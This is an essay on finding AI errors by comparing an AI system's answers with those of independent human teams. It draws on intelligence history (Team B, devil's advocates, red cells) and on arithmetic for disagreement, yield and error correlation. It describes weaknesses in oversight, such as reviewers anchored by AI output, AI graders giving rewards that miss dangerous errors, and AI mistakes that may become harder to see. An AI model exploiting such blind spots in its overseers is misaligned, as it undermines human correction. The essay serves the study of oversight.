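# Using disagreement between independent human teams and AI systems to find AI errors

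## Two ways for people to check an AI's judgement

AI systems now make judgements that trained people used to make, such as whether a skin lesion needs a biopsy, whether a news headline is true, or whether a mathematical proof holds. Some of these judgements are wrong, and people can check them in two ways. In review, a person sees the AI's answer and then judges it. In separate judgement, a person or team answers the same question without seeing the AI's answer and records the result before anyone compares the two. If the question has a single right answer and the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, and someone can then try to find out which.

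Review is the usual arrangement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) points out that when organisations use predictive AI alongside human experts, the AI mostly acts as an adviser whose recommendation a person accepts or rejects. In current debates, according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), oversight almost always means looking at a piece of AI output and deciding whether it is sound. The legal requirement is broader. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using a system, by monitoring it and intervening when necessary. That definition does not require the overseer to read the AI's answer first. Separate judgement is best known from intelligence work, where agencies have human teams assess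 the same question independently, a practice they call competitive analysis.

### Vehicles near a border

Suppose satellite images from the past ten days show several hundred army vehicles massing near a border. The government on the other side needs to know whether this is an exercise or preparation for an attack. An AI system analyzes the images, intercepted radio traffic and the dates of earlier exercises. It concludes in a two-page explanation that this is an exercise, because the same army has trained in the same valley for three autumns running and the radio traffic looks routine.

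Under review, an analyst reads those two pages and decides whether to sign them off. The dates and the account of the radio traffic check out, but the pages leave out a row of tents at the edge of one image. The AI system has classed the tents as stores, when they are actually a large field hospital. An analyst who follows the AI's argument point by point has no particular reason to look there.

Under separate judgement, a team of three analysts gets the same material and never sees the two pages. The work goes in five steps.

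1. Fix the question and the evidence. "Is this a threat?" will not do, because the two sides could give different answers and mean the same thing. "Are these vehicles here for an exercise, or to prepare an attack within thirty days?" will. Both sides get the same file, closed at the same hour.
2. Answer apart. The team does not see the AI's answer, its reasons or its confidence, and the AI system does not receive the team's notes.
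3. Record both answers. Each side commits to an answer, a level of confidence and its main reasons before anyone sees both. The AI's entry reads "exercise, 80%". The team's reads "attack, 65%", with the field hospital at the top of its reasons. Without a written record, a team that hears the AI's answer over lunch can come to remember having leaned that way all along.
4. Compare them. "Exercise" against "attack" is a disagreement. Had both sides answered "exercise", the comparison would have raised no alarm, and the field hospital would still have been there.
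5. Adjudicate the differences. Adjudication means investigating a disagreement and deciding which answer, if either, to act on. The arbiter, the person or group with that job, orders a sharper image of the tents, finds ambulances parked beside them, and sides with the team.

The rule about equal evidence can exclude useful information, because people often know things that never reach a database. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that humans and AI complement each other best when each has information the other lacks and that information matters to the decision. A team with its own informant across the border may well give better answers. But its disagreement with the AI system is then much weaker evidence of AI error, since the system may have judged correctly on the evidence it had.

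The hybrid confirmation tree is a simpler version of the separate design. One person and an AI system decide independently. If they agree, their decision is final, and if not, a second person breaks the tie. When Berger and colleagues applied this method to ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, the first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The rate ranged from 22% for judging whether book reviews were positive to 49% for spotting fake hotel reviews. Anyone who adopts the separate design can therefore expect to spend a lot of effort on step five.

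### What the check produces

In the border case, the most urgent result is a corrected decision, because the government gets a warning where the AI's report alone would have reassured it. The case also adds an entry to a record of AI errors. The developers may learn little from one misread field hospital, but a dozen would show them where the system is weak. They can also use the images, labelled with the right answer, to train the next version.

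Gaube and colleagues similarly divide oversight into layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient is doing real-time oversight. A designer who watches many cases for signs that the system is declining, and eventually retrains it, is doing systemic oversight. A hospital's compliance officer may use patient reports to insist on that retraining.

All of them need an oversight signal, which is any information that people use to detect or correct an AI system's errors in training, evaluation or use. Examples include a thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply and a doctor's correction of an AI's diagnosis. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) treat the ratings that people and AI systems give to AI output as an oversight signal, and ask how to make it stronger.

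An AI grader's scores can miss serious errors. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two medical answers, one with a safe instruction and one with a hundredfold error in the dose. An AI grader using a fixed list of criteria gave them indistinguishable scores. If developers use such scores as rewards in training, the model is not penalised for the overdose.

The decisions people make while reviewing an AI's findings can be nearly useless for counting the AI's errors, even when they are perfectly good for fixing the work under review. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers marked faults in 120 short AI-generated product ads with the findings of several AI judges on screen. The AI judge for product errors had flagged 91% of the scenes in which any reviewer marked the product as wrong. But it had flagged 70% of all scenes, so flagging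 the same number at random would have caught 70% of the marked ones. A more serious problem was that a reviewer's thumbs-up copied the AI's finding into the reviewer's own mark. The researchers measured the AI judges' accuracy with blind labels, made by people who had not seen the AI's output.

### Why checking gets harder

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how the overseer's job has grown. With older predictive systems, a person checked one output, such as a risk score. Generative systems produce long text or code, often with no single correct answer to compare it with. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, produce plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them.

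The checker's expertise matters as well as length. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that non-specialists cannot reliably tell whether an AI's analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound, so the analyst in the border example has to be a specialist. Specialists also miss errors. *Flow-by-Flow* recounts a lawsuit in which neither the lawyer who filed invented precedents nor the trial court noticed them, and the court relied on them in an order that a higher court vacated. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs.

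The mechanism is clearest in software. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) calls a defect silent when the code breaks a less obvious requirement, or fails on an unusual input, but still passes the checks on screen. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a controlled experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Participants felt confident while missing silent defects. Like the analyst who confirmed the dates of past exercises, they had run generic checks and had not looked for evidence that could show what was wrong.

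In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give reasons to expect that errors by AI systems doing safety research will become harder to see. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI mistakes may also look unlike human ones, and some arguments may be too difficult for a human reader to follow. Giving reviewers extra help might not solve the problem. In the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), structured assistance gave human judges no overall advantage over simply consulting the model.

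Separate judgement avoids one of these difficulties, since a team that never reads the AI's argument cannot be misled by it. But it doesn't help a team that lacks the skill to answer the question. The question must also be narrow enough for people to compare the answers. Two forty-page assessments of the border will differ in many details, which makes it hard to say whether they agree overall.

### What counts as an AI error

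So far the border example has assumed that somebody can find out who was right. How far that holds depends on the question.

For some tasks, people already know the correct answer or can quickly find it. Researchers who test people and AI systems on deepfake videos know which videos are fake, and a programmer can run a test on a piece of code. An AI error is then an answer that does not match the correct one. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "crisp", meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer. Crisp tasks are excellent for measuring how well a method of checking AI judgements works. People have less need for such a method when they use AI for these tasks day to day, because anyone who has the correct answers can compare the AI's answers with them directly.

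Other answers can be checked only later. Berger and colleagues' datasets include forecasts of geopolitical events and predictions of whether a released offender would be arrested again within three years. The border question is another example, and it shows two complications. First, if an AI system put the chance of an exercise at 80% and an attack follows, the system did not necessarily judge badly, because events with a well-judged 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. People need a run of cases, or a close look at the reasoning, to tell bad luck from bad judgement. Second, acting on an answer can destroy the evidence about whether it was right. If the government sends troops to the border and the vehicles go home, the warning may have prevented an attack, or the vehicles may have been there for an exercise all along, and nobody may ever learn which.

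Some questions never get settled because competent people keep disagreeing about the standard. Farrow and colleagues planted errors in AI-written medical answers and asked two clinical reviewers whether each error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The reviewers agreed on only 81 of the 117 pairs of original and altered answers (69%), even though every error was known to be present. Jain and colleagues mention another case, human preferences, where people are right by definition and the AI can only predict what they want. On unsettled questions, an "AI error" can only mean a departure from the answer that an agreed person, panel or rule would give, so the number of errors depends partly on the choice of arbiter.

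### Three questions about the method

Separate judgement requires people to do the whole job again. Whether that is worth the effort depends on whether it finds more AI errors than review does, what stops the two judgements from being independent, and how people should settle disagreements between them.

The main reason to expect separation to find more AI errors is anchoring, the influence of an answer people have already seen on their later judgement. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, is another reason. But the evidence is mixed. Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, the hybrid confirmation tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who received AI advice, but about 12 points less accurate on the cases where the AI was wrong. A method can therefore improve decisions overall and still do badly on its detection rate,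 the share of AI errors it reveals.

A human team and an AI system can make the same mistakes even if they never communicate. Error correlation is the degree to which they are wrong on the same cases, and when it is high, comparing their answers reveals few errors. If the AI system learned to read images from the team's old reports, both may mistake the field hospital for a storage site. Human analysts can also share an error with each other. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how analysts unanimously agreed before the Yom Kippur War of 1973 that Arab troop movements were no threat. People and AI models have many errors in common, but their errors seem to be less correlated than those of two AI models. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and AI models, and 0.60 between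 those of two models, on a scale where 0 means no association.

When a human and an AI disagree, the human is not always right. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a panel of AI judges and a human grader differed on 121 of 1,000 gradings. Another AI model adjudicated 40 of these blind and judged the human right in 22 and the AI judges right in 18. By that model's judgements, the yield, meaning the share of disagreements in which the AI is wrong, was 55%. Some of the disputes were about the grading standard itself, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

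A poor way of settling disputes can also let AI errors stand after the comparison has found them. In the hybrid confirmation tree, when the first person disagreed with a wrong AI answer, the tie-breaker rejected that answer only 47% of the time. By comparison, people who received wrong AI advice that contradicted their initial choice kept their choice 80% of the time. The tie-breaker in these calculations was another person answering from scratch, who could not look into why the first two answers differed.

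## Competing teams and red cells in intelligence analysis

The Team A/Team B exercise is the best-known American trial of competitive analysis. In the autumn of 1976, two groups in Washington studied the same secret files on Soviet nuclear forces and reached different conclusions about what the Soviet Union wanted. A Senate committee reviewed the exercise, and the CIA has since released many of the papers, so outsiders can see how the two teams worked and why many intelligence professionals remember it as a failure.

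### How Team B came about

Team A wrote a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by US intelligence agencies for the president and senior officials. The estimate, numbered 11-3/8, covered Soviet forces for intercontinental nuclear war, and its conclusions could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders such as the physicist Edward Teller, believed these estimates understated Soviet progress.

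According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board's chairman proposed a competitive analysis to President Ford in August 1975. William Colby, who headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, suggested that the board first examine an estimate already under way. According to the encyclopedia entry *Team B*, Colby doubted that an improvised outside group could be more thorough than the agencies. The board examined the estimate, found weaknesses in it and asked again for a competitive analysis in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed.

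There were three B Teams of outside experts, one each for Soviet air defences, the accuracy of Soviet missiles and Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the third. They competed with the agencies' own analysts, who had already begun that year's estimate and had a much wider range of topics to cover. The B Teams could examine the data available to those analysts. The two sides wrote their drafts independently, with only occasional direct contact, and met formally three times after the B Teams had finished their first drafts.

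The two sides had much the same evidence and drafted largely separately, but they were answering different questions. In its report, which the CIA later released as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B described its task as deciding whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the estimates suggested and, if so, explaining why the estimates had been unsatisfactory. The agencies' analysts had the harder job of saying what was most likely, since a skilled advocate can make a good case for many things that are probably false.

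The choice of members biased the exercise further. Team B's introduction acknowledges that the organisers deliberately picked people known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies' consensus. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* also says they deliberately chose critics of the prevailing view. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the team. Its members included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had been one of Colby's deputies, and its advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz.

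Team B's members had at most twelve weeks to absorb a vast amount of material and finish a draft, and they conceded that the result suffered for it. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) dates that meeting to 18 August. *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism* lists the team's report under 1 December and the official estimate under 21 December.

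### One bomber, two readings

Team B's central charge was mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an adversary thinks as one's own side does. American officials generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they saw deterring an attack as the only rational use of nuclear weapons. Team B argued that the estimates had attributed the same outlook to Soviet leaders, relying too heavily on "hard" data from satellites and other technical sources and too little on "soft" evidence such as Soviet military doctrine, political speeches and history. Team B concluded from the soft evidence that Soviet leaders thought they could fight a nuclear war and win it.

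The dispute over the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, shows how this worked on the narrow question of whether the Soviet Union intended to use the aircraft against the United States or only against nearer targets in Europe and China. Most of the agencies thought the Backfire could fly about 2,800 miles out and back without refuelling. A recent CIA analysis had lowered that estimate to between 1,850 and 2,100 nautical miles, which made the nearer targets look more likely.

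Team B replied that the unrefuelled range mattered little. Every Backfire that US intelligence had seen carried a refuelling probe, and with two refuellings even the weakest version could reach targets more than 3,000 nautical miles away. Team B also pointed out that the United States planned to use its own FB-111, which had an even shorter range, against Soviet targets with tanker support. This argument is hard to reconcile with Team B's main complaint, which was that analysts expected Soviet planners to behave like American ones.

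To its credit, Team B set out the evidence against its own reading. The Soviet Union had few tankers, its crews had practised little refuelling, and the bombers flew fairly short missions from bases unsuited to an attack on America. Still, Team B thought the aircraft could well have been designed for both roles. It forecast that perhaps 500 would be built by early 1984.

This disagreement was useful because it gave both sides specific evidence to look for next. More tankers, longer training flights or new northern bases would have supported Team B's view, while their continued absence would have supported the CIA analysts' view.

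The dispute about Soviet aims was much harder to test. Team B held that Soviet leaders had to mean what they told their own population, because contradictory instructions would confuse officials. When the leaders said something more reassuring to Westerners in private, Team B assumed that they were trying to influence foreign opinion. Under these assumptions, threatening speeches confirmed Team B's theory, and friendly remarks could not count against it. The physical evidence was ambiguous too. Team B cited more than 700 command posts and other facilities strengthened against nuclear attack as clear evidence that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war. But a government that only feared an attack would also have had reason to build them.

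On Soviet civil defence, Team B exposed a thinly supported judgement in the official estimate but replaced it with a bold one of its own. The 1974 estimate had dismissed Soviet shelters and evacuation plans in one sentence, saying they could not prevent massive casualties. Team B fairly objected that it knew of no serious study behind this claim. It then asserted that if current efforts continued, there was no reason to think the Soviet Union would fail to keep casualties at an acceptable level. It relied on a Soviet manual and on analyses by the US Strategic Air Command.

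### What the meetings changed

The technical meetings went well. The Senate committee found real give-and-take between the agencies and the panels on air defence and missile accuracy, and judged that those panels contributed constructively. The meetings on Soviet objectives were more contentious and settled less. Nobody had the job of deciding which side was right. The agencies had sent relatively junior specialists to argue with well-known and articulate opponents, so rank and debating skill may have mattered as much as evidence.

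The New York Times reported on the exercise on 26 December 1976. The press repeated a claim that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees", which the committee called incorrect. Team B probably did have some effect. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), its conclusions influenced US estimates of Soviet strategic intentions. The size of that effect is difficult to say because the estimates were already changing. In its report, Team B credited the agencies with a more realistic view of the Soviet build-up over the previous two years.

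### Was Team B right?

Team B had good grounds for criticising some of the earlier estimates. In the mid-1960s the agencies wrote that they did not believe the Soviet Union aimed to match the United States in intercontinental missiles, but by 1968 they projected that it would soon overtake the United States in land-based launchers. Shortly before Team B's critique, US intelligence had also learned that the Soviet military budget for 1970 was twice what it had estimated. This undermined the argument that economic pressure was holding the Soviet military back, though it did not prove that there were more missiles than analysts had counted.

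Many of Team B's own judgements proved poor. It described the Soviet economy as large and expanding, and did not expect civilian needs to constrain strategic forces in the foreseeable future. Its forecast of Backfire bomber numbers was far too high. *Team B* quotes the scholar Raymond Garthoff, who reviewed the declassified records and concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* addresses the larger fear that Moscow was acquiring the ability to destroy US nuclear forces in a first strike. It argues that the outcome of such an attack would have been highly uncertain and that the surviving US forces were formidable. A theoretical capability of this kind probably could not have won the Soviet Union anything.

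Two senators defended Team B early on, in separate views attached to the Senate committee's review. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that a one-sided team was reasonable because its purpose was to find out why past estimates had been misleading. He argued that it would have made sense to recruit people who had doubted the "missile gap" if a similar exercise had been run in 1962, after American fears of a gap in the Soviet Union's favour. He also noted that Team B's views had gone from heresy to respectability within a year. Malcolm Wallop argued that analysts in large organisations protect positions they have spent years building, and that separate teams, each making the best case it could, would force them to answer objections.

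Later defences make similar points. *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*, written ten years after the exercise, presents it as part of Washington's turn away from mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that each side deters the other because neither could survive a nuclear war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat, and argues that American analysts still make some of the mistakes Team B identified.

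These arguments show that Team B was influential and that some of its criticisms of method were sound. But Team B's standing in Washington in 1978 is poor evidence about Soviet intentions in 1976, because official opinion can move towards a mistaken view.

The critics objected mainly to how the team members were selected. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He noted that any participating department could already object to all or part of an estimate. The full committee thought outside criticism was legitimate, but found that the make-up of the team on objectives had predetermined the outcome. It also complained that this team had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates instead of following the organisers' agreement to write alternatives to the 1976 one. It recommended that future exercises use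 broadly representative panels and be monitored more closely.

Moynihan's defence works if the purpose is to hear the strongest case against an estimate, but not if people want to learn from the disagreement itself. The organisers chose the critics because they already disagreed. They were going to disagree whatever the files contained, so their disagreement was almost no evidence that the estimate was wrong. Any information was in their particular arguments, which someone still had to check.

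Nobody did so at the time. The Senate committee expressly declined to judge which side's estimates were correct and considered only procedure. Wallop protested that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy, and he was surely right. A committee can find that a contest was unfair by examining procedure alone, but it has to compare the estimates with outcomes to tell whether the contest improved anyone's judgement.

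### Devil's advocates in Washington and Israel

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the counterargument. American and Israeli intelligence both adopted the idea after failing to foresee the Yom Kippur War of October 1973. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) reproduces a joint US intelligence report from two days before the war that called a major outbreak of hostilities "unlikely for the immediate future". Later that month, Colby told Henry Kissinger that the agencies needed to build some automatic challenge to consensus into their work.

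Colby's staff spent more than a year on the idea. In January 1974 Graham, the general who later joined Team B, had a staff member play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, then asked how to make such roles permanent. Most of the managers the staff interviewed opposed the idea. Some thought people playing a part would drift into extreme positions, partly because everyone knew they were acting. One official asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an opposing view that nobody had grounds to believe. Another, George Carver, agreed that majorities are sometimes wrong but thought it rash to assume they always are.

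Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, wanted something more modest. His challenger would be an outsider who did not share the analysts' preconceptions and did not read all the incoming intelligence. The challenger would be useful more for this different perspective than for superior knowledge. In February 1975 Colby's staff proposed a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

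Israel created a permanent unit inside its Military Intelligence Directorate to challenge intelligence assessments. Its popular name, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase for the opposite view. In *Intelligence Supervision*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, Kobi Michael reviews a history of the unit based on internal documents. The history describes four ways to challenge an assessment, and arguing the opposite is only one of them. The others are a "shadow" approach, alternative thinking and peer review.

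The history describes several difficulties. The unit's members have a job that unsettles colleagues, which strains relations with the analysts they criticise. They may not know all the details or may have missed earlier discussions. They often struggle to identify a claim to attack, because analysts mix several arguments together in their assessments and do not state how firmly they hold them. The unit's effectiveness also depends heavily on how much the head of military intelligence trusts the head of the unit.

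Devil's advocates have sometimes been right when other analysts were wrong. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* recounts a case from the 2006 Lebanon war, when naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had missiles capable of hitting a ship. The devil's advocate disagreed, citing reports that the group had obtained them from Iran. Despite this correct assessment, an Israeli vessel had not switched on its defences when a missile struck it, killing four people.

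Something similar happened on a far larger scale in 2023. That September, the prevailing assessment in Israel was that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet in Gaza. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, drawing on a Channel 12 television report, describes four attempts by the unit's head to dispute this:

- On 21 September, a written note to senior decision-makers in the army and the government.
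- On 26 September, a second note, which like the first went to decision-makers on both sides.
- Also on 26 September, a speech at the intelligence branch's annual strategic assessment.
- On 27 September, an argument at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence.

Before Hamas attacked on 7 October, the unit's head argued that the group would soon start a confrontation because its strategic position was changing as Israel and Saudi Arabia moved towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority showed signs of recovery.

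The warnings reached the right people and were broadly right, but they made little difference. One reason may be that the unit had declined. By then it had only a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, and Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that cuts to its staff and its commander's rank had made it irrelevant. The unit's role may also have contributed, because when a unit's job is to argue the opposite, listeners cannot easily tell a routine objection from a serious warning.

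### Does it matter if the dissenter means it?

Psychologists have tested the objection that Colby's managers raised about playing a part. In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, small groups worked on a problem while one member argued against the majority. Sometimes the dissenter appeared sincere, and sometimes the group knew that the experimenters had assigned the role. Sincere dissent led the others to produce more original ideas, while assigned dissent tended to make them think of further support for what they already believed.

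Devil's advocates may still be useful. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of decision-making experiments found that groups did better with a devil's advocate than when they relied on an expert's recommendation that nobody challenged. The two results are consistent if an assigned critic is better than none and a sincere critic is better still. Both come largely from laboratory tasks, where participants' careers don't depend on the answer.

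Sincere dissent did not help in Israel. Shortly before the Hamas attack, a sergeant in the signals intelligence unit emailed senior officers to warn that the group's invasion plan was no longer only on paper. IDA, a US defence research institute, quotes a lieutenant colonel's response to the sergeant's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." The sergeant believed the warning and was not arguing an assigned position, but the officer could dismiss it without having to investigate. Nemeth's experiments measured how dissent affects the thinking of people in the same discussion, so they do not show that a superior with a settled opinion will act on it.

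### The Red Cell and the 2004 law

One or two days after the surprise attacks of 11 September 2001 (accounts differ), the CIA's director, George Tenet, ordered the creation of a red cell, a small standing group that would challenge existing analysis by thinking unconventionally. According to Clement, its members came mainly from the CIA's analytic directorate. The group began with terrorist threats and later covered most regions and subjects.

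The Red Cell meant its papers to provoke thought, not to serve as authoritative assessments. It produced "If Saddam Should Accept Exile…" in March 2003, on the eve of the Iraq war. A paper like this can alert readers to a possibility they had overlooked, but it does not conflict with an official assessment that Saddam will stay, because its writers need not think exile likely. A red cell never commits to a rival answer that people could later compare with the first one and with events, so it cannot find errors in the way separate judgement does.

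Congress made alternative analysis a legal duty in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which also created the post of Director of National Intelligence. The director's duties, in the wording Marchio quotes, included encouraging sound analytic methods and conducting "alternative analysis (commonly referred to as 'red team analysis')" of the information and conclusions in intelligence products. A 2007 directive on analytic standards required analysts to include alternative analysis "where appropriate" and, where possible, to use structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures for testing one's own reasoning.

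An analyst can satisfy that standard alone by adding a paragraph on what else the evidence might mean. The standard doesn't require a second team to work on the question, or to do so without seeing the first team's answer. A presidential commission on the failed assessments of Iraq's weapons went further in 2005 and called for a formal system of competitive analysis. It wanted the competing groups to be "licensed to be troublesome" and to take contrary positions of every kind. It criticized Team B for taking only more hawkish ones.

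By then, many practitioners took a harsher view of Team A/Team B. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote widely on analytic method, said in 2008 that the name brought to mind "predictable failure and entrenched warfare between long-term adversaries".

### A human team against an AI system

None of these exercises compared people with an AI system, but several of their faults would recur in one that did. The easiest to repeat is asking the two sides different questions, as happened with Team B. For example, an organisation might ask an AI system whether vehicles near a border are there for a military exercise, but ask its human team whether a case can be made that they are there for an attack. The team will probably find such a case, but this wouldn't show that the AI system had made a mistake.

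The human team's members should be chosen with the same care. A manager who picked people known to distrust AI would get plenty of disagreements, but these would be as weak a guide to the system's errors as Team B's dissent was to errors in the official estimate. Asking the team to look for flaws in the system's earlier reports would cause a related problem. Team B drafted separately, but it had spent weeks studying a decade of official estimates, so it formed its views in reaction to them. That is a good way to write a critique, but people who want an independent answer should keep the system's reports from the team until it has recorded its own answer.

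Separate judgement has an advantage over a devil's advocate as a source of dissent. Team members who have not seen the AI's answer do not know whether they are disagreeing with it, so they need neither an assigned role nor special courage to say what they think the evidence shows. If their answer conflicts with the AI's, the conflict reflects their actual judgement. There is still no guarantee that anyone will investigate it. The Israeli unit could present its arguments to the head of military intelligence and still change nothing, and the same could happen to a human team that contradicts a trusted AI system.

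Scoring disagreements should be easier with AI. Team A/Team B was a single contest over questions that took years to resolve. A history of the Israeli unit declines to judge its success by whether events proved it right, and instead emphasises the value of the competition over interpretation that it encouraged. An AI system can answer hundreds of similar questions, many with outcomes known within weeks, so an organisation can record which side was right and in what kinds of case. Without such a record, a manager has little basis for judging a new dispute except the reputation of the people and the system involved.

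The amount of work may be the hardest constraint. INSS, citing the same history, reports that the growing volume of data has widened the gap in resources between the few challengers and the intelligence organisation they are supposed to check, while the organisation increasingly trusts automation. AI systems that draft assessments would widen that gap further, since no human team could repeat them all. The rule that Colby's staff proposed in 1975 would at least limit the work by reserving extra scrutiny for papers where a mistake would do serious harm.

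## What a disagreement says about who is wrong

An organisation can score its AI system and its human team against known outcomes to estimate how often each is right and how often both are wrong on the same cases. It can then work out which side is probably wrong in a new disagreement before anyone investigates. If the AI system is much more accurate than the team, the team is more likely to be wrong, which makes it harder to use people to catch the AI's errors.

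### The arithmetic for a yes/no question

Suppose an AI and a human team both answer questions that have one right and one wrong answer, such as whether the vehicles near the border are there for an exercise or an attack. Let *a* be the share of questions the AI answers correctly and *h* the share the team answers correctly. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning the team is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong.

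With only two answers available, the sides disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. The team alone is wrong on a share *a*(1 − *h*) of the questions, and the AI alone is wrong on a share *h*(1 − *a*). It follows that:

- Disagreement rate = *a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)
- Detection rate = *h*
- Yield = *h*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

The detection rate, the share of AI errors that the comparison reveals, is just the team's accuracy, because an AI error shows up whenever the team gets that question right. The yield, the share of disagreements in which the AI is wrong, depends on both sides. Here is what happens over 10,000 questions when a team that is right 85% of the time works alongside better and better AI systems:

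| AI accuracy | AI errors | AI errors the team catches | False alarms (only the team is wrong) | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,200 | 59% |
| 97% | 300 | 255 | 1,455 | 15% |
| 99.5% | 50 | 43 | 1,493 | 3% |

In every row, the team makes 1,500 mistakes and catches 85% of the AI's errors. A better AI system leaves fewer errors to catch, but the team's own mistakes keep producing disagreements, so a growing share of disagreements come from human errors. The yield falls to 50% when the two sides are equally accurate. Beyond that point, an organisation that always sided with its team would make its decisions worse, so it needs an arbiter who can do better than always siding with the same party.

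Even when the yield is low, checking disagreements finds more AI errors than checking the same number of answers at random. If the AI system is 97% accurate, it is wrong in 3% of all answers but in 15% of disagreements. If it is 99.5% accurate, the figures are 0.5% and 3%. A more accurate team would increase the yield, mainly by raising fewer false alarms. If the team were right 95% of the time, the yield with the 97% accurate system would rise from 15% to 37%.

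The disagreement rate alone cannot show which side is making the mistakes. Swapping *a* and *h* leaves it unchanged, so a rate of 17% could come from a 97% accurate AI system and an 85% accurate team, or from the reverse. To find out which, someone has to settle a sample of the disputes.

### When both sides make the same mistakes

Independence is a generous assumption. Error correlation runs from 0, when errors are independent, to 1, when both sides are wrong on exactly the same questions. If the correlation is *r*, the share of questions that both sides get wrong is:

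(1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) + *r* × √[*a*(1 − *a*)*h*(1 − *h*)]

The other outcomes follow by subtraction. For a 97% accurate AI system and an 85% accurate team, 10,000 questions divide up like this:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,245 | 8,367 |
| Only the AI wrong | 255 | 133 |
| Only the team wrong | 1,455 | 1,333 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 167 |
| **Detection rate** | 85% | 44% |
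| **Yield** | 15% | 9% |
| **AI errors among agreed answers** | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly halves the detection rate, because it moves 122 of the AI's 300 errors into the "both wrong" row. At these accuracies the correlation cannot go above about 0.42, at which point the team shares all of the AI's errors and catches none.

For the same reason, a correlation measured on one task should not be applied to another where the people and the AI are both much more accurate. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between people and AI models on tasks where both were right less than two-thirds of the time, and the people still answered correctly in over a third of the cases the models got wrong. With a 97% accurate AI system and an 85% accurate team, the same correlation would imply a detection rate below 2%.

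Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that the AI is right. Before the comparison, an AI answer has a 3% chance of being wrong. If errors are independent, the team's agreement cuts that chance to about 0.5%. If they have a correlation of 0.2, agreement cuts it only to 2%. An organisation that stops checking whenever the two sides agree would then miss more than half of the AI's errors.

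Studies of AI judges, models that grade other models' output, show that agreement can be misleading. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten judges and found that, because they shared errors, even their unanimous agreement provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. Switching to a different model family or prompt style did not remove the overlap. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 judges on three sets of questions about how one sentence bears on another. All 32 contradicted the human reference answer on 38 questions in one set, 8 in another and 4 in the third. If the judges' errors were independent, the expected number would be far below one in each set. Some of those reference answers may be wrong. The paper also notes that such clusters can appear simply because some questions are harder than others, an explanation software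 engineers had worked out forty years earlier.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

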